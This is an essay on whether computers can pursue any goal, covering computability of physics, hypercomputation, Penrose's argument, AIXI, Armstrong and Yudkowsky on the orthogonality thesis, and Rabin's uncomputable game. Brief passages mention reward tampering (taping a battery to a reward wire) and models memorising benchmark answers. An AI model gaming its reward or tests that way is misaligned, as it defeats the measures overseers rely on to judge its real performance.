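The best evidence for the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis is that scientists have successfully simulated many kinds of systems. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, points out some limits to such simulation. If a process is truly random, a program can show the possible outcomes but can't predict which one will occur. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the initial state grows exponentially, so the simulation soon diverges from the real system. Measuring the initial state more precisely only delays this.

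Randomness is less of a problem for policies, because a policy can assign probabilities to actions and a machine can flip coins to choose among them. Chaos makes a particular system hard to predict, but a policy can act well without predicting the system far ahead. A weather simulation that goes wrong after two weeks is still useful for deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards gave a more direct counterexample. They showed that the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions can take a computable starting state to behaviour that no program can calculate. Nobody knows whether a real wave could start in such a state. Even if one could, Copeland and Shagrir think this would not refute Thesis M, on the reasonable assumption that a spreading wave isn't computing anything.

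### Questions about endless systems

The Total thesis is much easier to doubt. A universal Turing machine is a counterexample if we count it as a physical system despite its endless tape. Although a program can compute each of the machine's steps, no program can determine, for every input, whether the machine will halt.

Physicists have found a similar example in the theory of materials. A material's *spectral gap* is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. A material is "gapless" if its possible energies rise continuously from the lowest one. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no program can always determine from the forces between neighbouring particles whether a material has a gap. Their proof applies to quantum particles on a square grid that grows without limit.

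For each input n to a universal Turing machine, "Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" constructs forces that produce a gap of at least 1 if the machine halts on n, and no gap if it runs forever. The state of lowest energy contains a record of the entire computation, and reaching the halting state adds a little energy. The energy added by a single computation shrinks toward zero as the grid grows, so the forces also arrange the grid into a non-repeating tiling with squares of larger and larger sizes, each holding its own copy of the computation. If the machine halts, the number of copies that halt grows with the area of the grid, and so does the total added energy.

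Later work extended the result to one-dimensional chains with prescribed conditions at the ends, which can affect the gap. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, proved that the problem remains undecidable in the interior of an infinite chain. They also found an algorithm that produces upper bounds arbitrarily close to the gap. No algorithm can do the same for lower bounds, so there is no general way to calculate how close an upper bound is to the gap.

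*Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, July 2026) shows that adding an arbitrarily small energy term at every site makes the spectral gap problem decidable for the original family of chains, because it is then enough to check chains up to a fixed length. The result covers only one kind of disturbance to one family of models, but it weakens the case that the undecidability occurs in nature, because no real material matches the model's equations exactly.

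Even if it does occur, nobody could use it to build the agent with the buttons. A program can calculate the gap of any finite grid to any accuracy, but it can't calculate in general how the gap behaves as the grid keeps growing. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) similarly argues that undecidable statements in physics would show that nature can do more than Turing machines only if some physical process had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next.

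### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

The halting problem would be easy for a machine that could finish an infinite number of steps. Suppose a Turing machine takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. After n steps it has used

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

moments, so it completes every step within two moments. To find out whether a program halts, this *accelerating machine* first writes 0 on a particular square of its tape. It then simulates the program, and if the program halts, the machine goes back and changes the 0 to 1. If the program runs forever, the 0 stays. After two moments the square holds the right answer.

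The accelerating machine shows that a machine could solve the halting problem without contradiction, but it is hopeless as a hardware design. If the first step takes a second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, the 51st must take less than a millionth of a billionth of a second, with infinitely many steps still to follow.

General relativity offers a way to get the same effect from an ordinary computer. Time passes at different rates for different observers, and in some solutions of Einstein's equations, called *Malament-Hogarth spacetimes*, the whole endless future of one traveller lies in the past of another. Copeland and Shagrir describe how Németi and his collaborators would use this:

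1. An observer writes down 0, sends the program to a computer on Earth, and sets off for a large, slowly rotating black hole.
2. The computer runs the program and sends a signal if it halts.
3. As the observer falls in, time on Earth passes faster and faster relative to the observer's own clock, without any upper limit.
4. By a certain time on that clock, the computer's entire future is over. If a signal has arrived, the observer changes the 0 to 1.

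Németi's group argue that the observer can survive, because the black hole's rotation counteracts the gravity that would otherwise tear the observer apart. They say their design is "not in conflict with presently accepted scientific principles". The design is a stronger counterexample than the accelerating machine because the computer never has to run faster than normal.

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, dispute this. They define the speed-up α as the time available to the computer divided by the time that passes for the observer. In ordinary flat space, an observer can gain time by accelerating, like the travelling twin who comes home younger than the one who stayed behind. But quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating observer feels heat, called Unruh radiation, in proportion to the acceleration.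 For an observer who can withstand temperatures up to T, and whose own clock advances by τ, they derive

ln α ≤ πTτ

in units where the speed of light and the constants of Planck and Boltzmann equal 1. The speed-up can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the trip, but it is always finite. The bound is extremely generous. In everyday units, it would allow an observer who can stand room temperature to gain a factor of about e to the power 10¹⁴ in one second, while accelerating at roughly 10²² times Earth's gravity. Engineering problems would stop anyone long before this.

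The black hole proposal fails for other reasons. Black holes slowly evaporate, so the computer outside cannot run forever. Surrounding the hole with heat at its own temperature would keep it from shrinking, but given endless time the computer would almost certainly meet a particle with enough energy to destroy it. A proposed principle of quantum gravity also implies that any observer who reaches the inner horizon, where the infinite speed-up would occur, burns up there. A single trip could still provide an enormous but finite speed-up.

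A finite speed-up doesn't help with the halting problem. If the program hasn't halted by the time the computer stops working, the observer is left with a recorded 0 that may be wrong. Borsten and Kim's argument relies on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity, and they exclude observers who travel as pure information at the speed of light. So the argument doesn't prove Thesis M, but it removes much of the support for the best-known counterexample.

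Copeland and Shagrir say there is "not a shred of evidence" that the Total thesis is false in the actual universe, but they think it is premature to call it true. The same evidence supports Thesis M, which claims much less. It is reasonable to assume that a program, using random coin flips if necessary, can compute the policy of any hardware that people know how to build.

### From physics to the brain

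If physics is computable, a short argument seems to show that computers can do anything people can:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy.
3. So a computer can do what a brain does.

The second step is the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, an empirical claim that is plausible but unproved. The argument fails when people cite the Church-Turing thesis instead, as they often do. Piccinini, following Copeland, uses the name *Church-Turing fallacy* for the idea that this thesis and the view that the mind is a mechanism together imply that the mind computes or that a Turing machine can simulate it. The Church-Turing thesis does not apply to the brain until someone shows that a person could calculate by rote what the brain does.

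One of Piccinini's examples is a passage by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who write that a computer with the right program and enough memory and time "can compute any rule-governed input–output function". The halting function is a counterexample, because it follows a definite rule but no program can compute it. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland adds that Turing never claimed that his machines mark the limit of what machines can do. Copeland argues that, for all anyone has shown, the brain could be a machine that exceeds the limits of Turing machines.

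Piccinini also rejects arguments about the brain that replace the Church-Turing thesis with a physical one. Thesis M applies only to things that compute, and whether the brain computes is in dispute. The Deutsch-Wolfram thesis applies to brains, but it applies equally to stomachs and storms, so it can't show that computation explains thinking.

This seems right as a criticism of theories of the mind, but it doesn't matter much for policies. To replace a person in some job, a machine needs to respond suitably to what happens, whether or not the person's neurons were computing.

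The case for a program is stronger still if we consider only a human lifetime. If a person can distinguish finitely many sensations and perform finitely many different actions in that time, a lookup table can match the person's policy as closely as one likes, even if the brain is a hypercomputer. Piccinini objects to a related argument by the philosopher Judson Webb, saying that Turing's reasons for finite limits apply only to people who are calculating. But the lookup table requires only that differences in sensation or movement below some size don't affect the job, so it would work even if the brain had infinitely many states. Nobody knows how to fill in the table, so this shows only that a program exists.

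### Penrose on mathematical insight

The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but denies that a computer could simulate it. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argues that mathematicians can recognize truths that no program could establish.

Suppose a program A contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a program never halts. Given two numbers q and n, A halts only when it has established that the qth program runs forever on input n. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that whatever it establishes is true. Always giving A the same number twice yields a program with one input, which appears in the list of programs, say at number k. On input k, the kth program does what A does when given k twice. If the kth program halted on input k, A would have established that it runs forever on that input, which contradicts A's soundness. So the kth program runs forever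 on input k.

We have now established something that A can't. Penrose concludes that A did not contain all our methods, and that the same would be true of any program we could know to be sound.

The standard reply is that we have established only that if A is sound, the kth program runs forever on input k. A program can derive that too. To drop the condition, mathematicians would have to know that A is sound. But a program that captured all of their reasoning might be too long and complicated for them to understand, and it might not be sound, because mathematicians make mistakes. Turing similarly said in a 1947 lecture that such theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes.

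Penrose responds that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so the argument should be about what they can establish in principle. This weakens the argument's connection with the brain, because an idealised mathematician who eventually corrects every error is not a physical object, just as a Turing machine with an endless tape is not. The actual brain might still run a fallible program.

Penrose also needs a physical process that no program can simulate, and looks for one in a future theory of quantum gravity. Nobody has found such a process in the brain. Piccinini sees little reason to think that nerve cells can use the exotic physics that hypercomputer designs rely on.

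### Landgrebe and Smith on missing models

The most recent objection, from Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), is that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can obtain the mathematical models it would need. This objection doesn't depend on uncomputable physics. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is entirely physical, and they say their thesis is compatible with brain simulation being possible in principle.

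They object that the argument from physics assumes we already have the equations and the initial state. To simulate a brain this way, we would have to specify the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all this. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path that one brain might take, and wouldn't predict the open environment in which the brain acts.

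This is a good reason not to expect anyone to build an intelligent machine by copying a brain particle by particle, but a capable policy doesn't have to come from such a copy. If a person had slept slightly worse last night, their particles would be arranged very differently this morning, but they could still drive to work. AlphaGo learned to win at go without a model of any go player's brain. Go has fixed rules, so AlphaGo's success doesn't show that the same approach works everywhere, but it does show that matching what people achieve can be much easier than simulating them.

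Landgrebe and Smith's second argument applies to any program that learns from data. They say human life is *non-ergodic*, meaning roughly that averages over many cases may not describe what happens along a single path through time. In an example they borrow from the physicist Ole Peters, each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% per round. But a typical player who keeps playing loses about 5% per round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Similarly, they argue, a program trained on past data has no guarantee of performing well once circumstances change.

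However, a good policy for Peters's gamble is easy to find. A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss. A win and a loss together multiply it by 1.0125, so the typical player gains about 0.6% per round. Non-ergodicity alone is therefore no obstacle to acting well. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example is much simpler than real complex systems, and the policy depends on knowing the odds. Real environments are harder because the odds can change without warning.

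A program may still succeed without a guarantee. People also learn from the past, with no guarantee that they will cope with the future. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If they are right, a physical system can act well in an environment that nobody can model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith would need a further argument to show that no trained program can do the same.

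Landgrebe and Smith do not claim to have found one in test results. They report that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, in February 2026. An audit of 138 of its problems had found serious flaws in 59.4%, and several models could reproduce some of the answers from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a bad test doesn't show that an ability is absent, and that models still get measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to prevent memorisation. They still predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines can't deal with anything absent from their training data. The scores they mention are already evidence against the strongest form of that prediction.

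## The argument that any goal can be given to a program

If a program can compute the policy of any machine that people know how to build, then programs can do whatever those machines can. This still leaves open whether every goal has a program. The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early argument, based on a theorem about simplified nerve cells, that seems to imply every goal does.

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described networks of idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent. In the version that von Neumann (1951) used in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, each neuron has a threshold of 1 or 2. It fires if at least that many of its excitatory inputs have just fired together and none of its inhibitory inputs has. A neuron with two excitatory inputs fires only when both do if its threshold is 2, and when either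 does if its threshold is 1. A neuron with threshold 1, one excitatory input and one inhibitory input fires when the excitatory input does and the inhibitory input doesn't. With enough of these neurons, and one that fires all the time, an engineer can build a network that implements any finite table of inputs and outputs.

A suitable finite network can realise any behaviour that a finite table describes. Von Neumann went further and concluded that such a network can realise anything that "can be completely and unambiguously put into words". That isn't true in general, because the rule "press green if the program halts and red if it runs forever" is complete and unambiguous, yet no network can follow it. McCulloch and Pitts had claimed only that a network exists for any logical expression "satisfying certain conditions".

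Piccinini calls von Neumann's statement perhaps the earliest example of the Church-Turing fallacy. A similar argument is sound. If the brain's activity is computation in the relevant sense, then by the Church-Turing thesis a Turing machine can carry it out, and by McCulloch and Pitts's result so can a network, possibly with a tape attached. But this argument assumes that the brain computes, which von Neumann was trying to show. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) makes a more recent version of the inference, presenting the thesis as implying that a Turing machine could in theory solve any "well-defined cognitive task" that involves discrete symbols. However, the halting problem is also well defined, and no Turing machine can solve it.

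Von Neumann raised two doubts that have held up better than his conclusion. The network might be too large to build, and some behaviour might be impossible to put into words. We can easily describe how to recognise a triangle with straight sides. We can then add triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines and triangles that consist only of shading, but the list keeps growing and it becomes unclear what belongs on it. For visual similarity in general, he suspected that the simplest description might be the wiring of the visual brain. Anyone who wants a machine to "keep the garden tidy" has the same difficulty describing what "tidy" means, whatever computer they use.

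### Four steps from a goal to a machine

The modern argument asks for a description of the goal instead of the behaviour, and leaves it to a program to work out what to do:

1. State the goal as a utility function.
2. Take a general optimiser, a program that accepts any utility function and looks for a policy with high expected utility.
3. Run the optimiser on a universal machine.
4. Shrink it until it fits real hardware and answers in time.

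All four steps work for the robot in the corridor. The lamp is on the left or right, the robot goes left or right, and it finds the charger or doesn't. That makes eight complete histories, so eight numbers can specify any utility function. A short program can read those numbers, calculate the expected utility of each of the four deterministic policies and output the best one. If finding the charger scores 1, the program outputs "toward the lamp", with an expected utility of 0.9. If missing the charger scores 1 instead, it outputs "away from the lamp", also with 0.9. If only ending up on the left scores 1, it outputs "always left", with an expected utility of 1. The calculation has the same number of steps for each goal, and nothing in it favours one goal over another.

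We can show that this program works by writing it down and running it, and Turing proved that a universal machine can run it, so neither claim needs the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis is useful mainly when someone has described a planning method exactly but hasn't programmed it, or has proved that no Turing machine computes a certain policy and wants to conclude that no rote method does.

The corridor is easy because we know every history and its probability in advance. The modern argument requires an optimiser that can also work in an unfamiliar environment.

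### AIXI

The usual example is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It receives an observation o and a numerical reward r after each action a, and tries to collect as much total reward as possible by its last step, m. It has no information about its environment at the start, so it considers every program that could be producing what it observes. The weight it gives to a sequence of observations and rewards, supposing that it takes the actions a₁ to aₘ, is

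ξ(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−length of q)

The sum covers every program q that outputs exactly those observations and rewards when a universal machine U runs it on those actions. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations but doesn't rule out complicated ones. At step k it chooses the action

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ)

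Each "max" is over one of AIXI's actions, from aₖ to aₘ, and the sum that follows it is over the environment's possible responses. ("Arg max" means the action that gives the maximum.) So AIXI plans to the end of its life, assuming that it will choose the best action at each turn and averaging over everything it can't control.

Suppose the lamp and the charger have both been on the left every time so far, and the lamp is now on the right. Suppose only two programs fit this history. One is 10 bits long and puts the charger on the lamp's side, and the other is 12 bits long and always puts the charger on the left. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% and rolls right. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any history, which is one reason no computer can run AIXI exactly.

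In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) reports that an approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still treat the theory behind AIXI as describing the endpoint of machine intelligence.

### Armstrong's unlimited designer

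In *General purpose intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong uses AIXI to defend a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up. He argues that any other goal someone can measure can be turned into a reward signal, and that AIXI will pursue whatever the signal rewards.

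AIXI can't exist, so Armstrong needs a way to get from it to a real machine. He imagines an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources, whose task is to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve the same goal there. If this agent can succeed, a suitable design exists, even though the agent itself is impossible.

A machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so for any goal at least one of them is best or tied for best. The unlimited designer could find such a program, but it may still do badly. For example, suppose the goal is to press the right button, green or red, for every program. This goal is short and doesn't mention the agent's intelligence, so neither of Armstrong's exclusions applies. But even a designer who knew all the answers could give a real machine only as many as its memory can hold.

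Armstrong can reply that an agent can have a goal it can't achieve. He says that disproving a basic rule of classical logic is "a perfectly fine goal", although an intelligent agent would quickly realise what it involves. A machine with the two buttons could run each program for a while, look for a proof that it never stops, and guess if neither gives an answer. It could be very capable, and would clearly be pursuing the goal, without following the best policy. So the orthogonality thesis may still hold even if hardware can't carry out every goal-directed policy.

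Armstrong also argues that denying his thesis has a strange consequence: there would have to be a goal that no efficient real-world algorithm could have, so even a highly motivated human society with a million years to work would fail to design an algorithm with that goal. He counts such a society as an algorithm, and thinks that people with a strong enough motive could pursue almost any goal directly. An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* makes a similar point about individuals. People with a gun to their heads will work hard for goals they would never have chosen, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. A designer could put both roles into one program, with one part that measures progress toward the goal and another that does whatever the first part requires. This argument is more persuasive than the one from AIXI because it starts from agents that exist, but it applies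 only to goals that the measuring part can check.

Armstrong claims only to have made the orthogonality thesis more likely for agents that people could build, not to have proved it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) says that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a goal of our choice may not be "practically easy", even if we knew how to build the intelligent part. He also notes that complicated goals take up memory, so a very unintelligent system might not be able to have them. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts the grains of sand on a beach than one with human-like values.

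### Agents as tractable as their goals

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online encyclopedia associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses a thought experiment to show what pursuing a goal requires. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces a lot of them. Neither question is especially hard, and a machine could answer them without being paid. According to the weak form of the thesis, an agent that pursues paperclips for their own sake is therefore possible. The strong form adds that this agent doesn't have to be twisted or inefficient, because goal-directed agents are "as tractable as their goals".

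The strong form seems to be the best formulation, but it doesn't tell us which goals are tractable. No agent could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and if a goal required breaking a strong hash function (one that is extremely hard to reverse), humans couldn't achieve it either, even if they were paid to. Someone who accepts the strong form still has to settle the questions about programs, memory and time for each goal.

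One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that there are so many possible minds that some must want paperclips. If a million bits describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 chances to find one that does. But the same reasoning would show that some highly capable mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. One commenter on Yudkowsky's article compares it to arguing that some whole number must have two prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. Yudkowsky agrees that the argument from numbers is weak and relies more on explicit constructions. Mathematicians can write down formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that leave the utility function open. Anyone who thinks that all efficient agents must be benevolent then has to explain why such a formula can be shrunk to a practical size for benevolent goals but not for paperclips.

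This is a fair challenge when two goals are about equally hard to achieve, but it doesn't show that the formula can be shrunk for either. In early 2017, the most recent self-modifying agents that Arbital describes needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size n takes 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, the number of steps for a statement of size 10 has 309 digits.

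### Rewards and diamonds

AIXI does not accept every goal. Arbital points out that the version with limits on program length and running time can be set up only to pursue direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to give it the goal of creating huge diamonds. If a robot gets its reward through a wire that carries current whenever it touches the charger, taping a battery to the wire would produce the same reward. Armstrong wrote in a draft that AIXI works for any utility function, but the published version mentions only reward signals.

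Yudkowsky doesn't think this refutes the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some possible design can have the goal, not that AIXI can. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI by replacing its sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the whole history, and prove that an optimal policy exists.

However, a history contains only what the agent did and sensed, and a real diamond and a perfect fake may produce the same history. The agent can't respond to them differently, but it can estimate how likely each is. Its utility function could therefore score each history by the expected number of real diamonds given that history. To write such a function, the designer needs a rule for finding the diamonds in every program that AIXI considers. Those programs only have to predict sensor readings, and they don't label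 anything "diamond". One might describe the world as atoms and another as fields. The difficulty is therefore in the first step of the argument, stating the goal in a form that the optimiser can use.

### Which universal machine?

AIXI's weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the universal machine U. For pure prediction, the choice of U hardly matters. Changing U changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a constant, because a fixed program can translate between the two machines, so a predictor makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this guarantee does not extend to AIXI.

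For any computable policy, such as "never move", the universal Turing machine U can be chosen so that AIXI gives a high weight to one particular hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world is normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but after the first departure every reward is 0 forever. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are averages of future rewards. If the hypothesis has ten times the weight of AIXI's ordinary beliefs, its probability is 10/11, and moving is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI will therefore never move as long as it expects more than 0.1 from staying still. It will also never discover its mistake, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes, and both hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that doesn't move. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees what comes next whatever it guessed.

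Leike and Hutter prove that if the lifetime is finite, then for any policy there is a choice of U under which AIXI follows it. So Armstrong's claim that AIXI is more successful than any other agent is true only relative to a particular U. If we required U to be "natural", in the sense that short programs translate between it and some reference machine, we would then have to choose the reference machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes.

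Exploration is a more promising remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts on it for a while. The agent that never moves would pick its ordinary beliefs about one time in eleven, and might then discover that moving is safe. (If moving really did lead to disaster, it would discover that too.)

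The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks these results point to a deeper mistake, which is to treat software as if it had behaviour of its own. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it. He compares the idea of an intelligent program to Descartes' idea of a mind separate from the body. Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, concludes that the orthogonality thesis is false. He argues that the universal machine is a kind of body and that every body is biased toward some goals, so intelligence and goals aren't independent.

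This seems to confuse the computer that runs the agent's program with the machine U in AIXI's formula. Moving a program to another computer with enough memory may change its speed, but not the policy it computes. Changing U does change the policy, but U is part of the definition of the agent and determines its initial beliefs. The agent that never moves maximizes expected reward, as every version of AIXI does. It does badly because its beliefs about what will happen if it moves are very wrong.

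Bennett is right that we can't always swap one goal for another and expect the agent to do equally well. A robot with wheels and no arms is better at reaching chargers than at folding shirts, whatever program it runs. But the orthogonality thesis is only that a suitable agent exists for more or less any goal, and a designer who knows the goal can choose a body and initial beliefs to suit it. Bennett himself says that every policy can be optimal with the right body.

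### What a goal might cost

Even if every goal has a suitable agent, there may be no single agent that is good at all of them. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, starts from an extended Church-Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine with the right body and a fast enough computer can match any physical system at learning and achieving goals. But he argues that no finite agent can efficiently learn to achieve every goal in a complex environment, because each new range of goals requires information that the agent must have from the start. In his example, an agent that starts with the right 400 million bits learns as much in 25 years as a human does, while a billion agents evolving in parallel without those bits would need about 170 million years. Raj's principles are hypotheses and his numbers are rough guesses, but they show that even a very strong version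 of the thesis is compatible with severe limits on what any one program can learn.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a different worry about efficiency. In the discussion below the Arbital article, he says that the only robust argument for orthogonality is that unlimited agents can probably have any goal, and that this tells us nothing about efficiency. He suggests several ways in which some goals might cost more than others:

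- An agent may contain many internal processes, some of which tend to spread at the expense of its goal. Suppressing them takes constant effort, and an agent that only wants to expand its own influence might need less of it.
- Useful algorithms may be built around optimising sensory signals, so that directing them at anything else uses up a fixed share of the agent's resources.
- Parts of the agent may need to contain information about the goal in order to serve it, which makes complicated goals more expensive than simple ones.

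Christiano thinks that if orthogonality fails, it is more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. He offers these ideas only as possibilities, and says the more important point is how little anyone knows about the question. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Yudkowsky was willing to call the thesis true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, while Christiano wanted the difference in efficiency to shrink toward zero as agents become more sophisticated.

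Christiano estimated how a 5% loss of productivity would affect one of two competing projects if the more productive one won everything. He assumed that the projects' productivity typically varies by a factor of two for unrelated reasons. The project with the 5% loss would still win about 48% of the time. He called such a loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic". It would matter more with more rivals, or in a longer competition in which luck averages out. A machine working alone may lose much less. If a robot has a minute to choose an end of the corridor and needs only a second, thinking 5% more slowly doesn't affect its expected utility.

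## Goals with no best policy, and best policies with no program

Some goals have no best policy, and others have one that no program can compute, however much time the machine has.

A contradictory goal still has a best policy. If a robot's goal is to be at both ends of a corridor at once, every history scores 0, so every policy ties for best, including standing still. The robot can't achieve the goal, but a very short program can implement a best policy.

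### Waiting one more step

In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can wait or act at each step. If it first acts at step t, its only reward is 1 − 1/t. Acting at step 2 is worth 0.5 and acting at step 100 is worth 0.99, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. No policy is best, because acting one step later is always better. Choosing the step at random doesn't help, since the average reward is still below 1, and acting at a late enough fixed step earns more.

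A near-best policy is easy to compute if the "highest achievable" utility means the ceiling of 1 that policies can approach. An agent that counts to 100 and then acts comes within 0.01 of it. Whenever utility is bounded, however small a margin we choose, some policy comes that close to the ceiling. If the reward were t instead of 1 − 1/t, utility would have no ceiling, and no policy would even be near-best.

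The same thing can happen against a very simple opponent. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* describes a small finite-state machine that uses random coin flips to play this game forever. Against it, a player who shows tails k times and then heads forever gets an expected long-run average of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, while a player who shows tails forever gets −1. Increasing k always raises the average, but no finite k reaches the maximum of 1, though ten tails come within 0.001 of it.

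A best policy always exists for the *continuous* utility functions in Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI. Continuity means that for any infinite history and any margin, there is a step after which nothing that happens can change the score by more than that margin. The waiting example breaks this condition because an agent that waits forever scores 0, but however long it has waited, it could still act and score almost 1.

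Continuity guarantees a best policy when an agent has finitely many actions and observations. Some sequence of deterministic policies has expected utilities that approach the least upper bound. Infinitely many of these policies must agree on the first action. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do at the second step, and so on. These shared choices define a new policy that, for any number of steps, matches policies in the sequence with expected utility as close to the bound as we like. If the effect of later steps on expected utility shrinks to zero, as continuity requires, the new policy reaches the bound. In the waiting example, which lacks continuity, the policies "act at step 10", "act at step 11" and so on agree on longer and longer waits, so the new policy is to wait forever, which is the worst policy.

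Discounting makes a sum of bounded rewards continuous. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, acting is worth about 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, so the best policy is to act at step 4. A goal can have a best policy without being continuous, though. The goal "act at some point" is discontinuous for the same reason as before, but acting immediately is a best policy.

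### Rabin's game

In 1957 Michael Rabin described a three-move game with no chance and no hidden information. One player has a strategy that always wins, but no program can carry out such a strategy. Suppes (1958), reviewing Rabin's paper, called this "intuitively surprising", because classical results guarantee that a winning strategy exists.

The game uses a program that produces an endless list of whole numbers, g(1), g(2), g(3) and so on. The set of all numbers on the list is called G. Both players know the program, and they move as follows:

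1. Player I picks a whole number i.
2. Player II sees i and picks a whole number j.
3. Player I sees j and picks a place k on the list.

Player I wins if g(k) = i + j, and player II wins otherwise. So player II needs i + j to be a number that never appears on the list. If infinitely many numbers are missing from G, a suitable j always exists, and picking the smallest one is a winning policy.

Rabin chose G to be a *simple set*, which means that a program can list G, that infinitely many numbers are missing from it, and that no program can list infinitely many of the missing numbers without also listing a member of G. Suppose a program computes a winning reply f(i) to every opening i. Then another program can list the sums 0 + f(0), 1 + f(1), 2 + f(2) and so on. All of these sums are missing from G because f always wins, and infinitely many of them are different because i + f(i) is at least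 i. No program can produce such a list if G is simple, so no program can compute f.

Emil Post showed in 1944 that simple sets exist. To construct one, G, we number all the programs that print whole numbers, whether or not they ever stop printing. We run them all, a few steps at a time, and put into G the first number greater than 2n that the nth program prints, if there is one. If the nth program prints infinitely many different numbers, it eventually prints one greater than 2n, so it prints a member of G. Infinitely many numbers are missing from G because, for every n, more than half of the numbers from 1 to 2n are missing. Only the first n − 1 programs can put any of those numbers into G, and each adds at most one.

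Player II can compute entries in the list for a long time and check that i + j hasn't appeared, but it may still appear later, at a place player I can name. This is a problem only if both i and k are unlimited. If k were at most a million, player II could compute the first million entries and avoid them. If i were at most a million, player II could win every time with a lookup table of a million replies.

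Accepting a near-best policy does not help a deterministic player. The only scores are 0 and 1, so a policy that comes within 0.1 of the best after every opening has to win after every opening. Every computable policy loses after infinitely many openings, because if it lost after only finitely many, a lookup table could correct those losses.

There are two ways around this, and both change what is required. One is to have player I draw the opening at random from a known distribution, so that player II can do well on average without having a good reply to every opening. For example, if player I tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and opens with the number of tosses, player II can win more than 99.9% of games using a table of winning replies to openings 1 to 10.

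Player II can also flip coins. If we replace 2n with 1,000n in Post's construction, fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers up to 1,000n are in G. Player II can then pick j at random from a range much larger than i and lose only about once in a thousand games, whatever the opening. This works only because G is sparse. Post also constructed "hypersimple" sets, against which no program with a fair coin can guarantee even a 1% chance of winning after every opening. If such a program existed, we could compute a finite set of sums for each i that covers more than 99% of the program's replies. At least one sum in each set would be missing from G. By choosing larger and larger openings, we could list infinitely many of these sets, no two of which share a number, and the definition of a hypersimple set rules this out.

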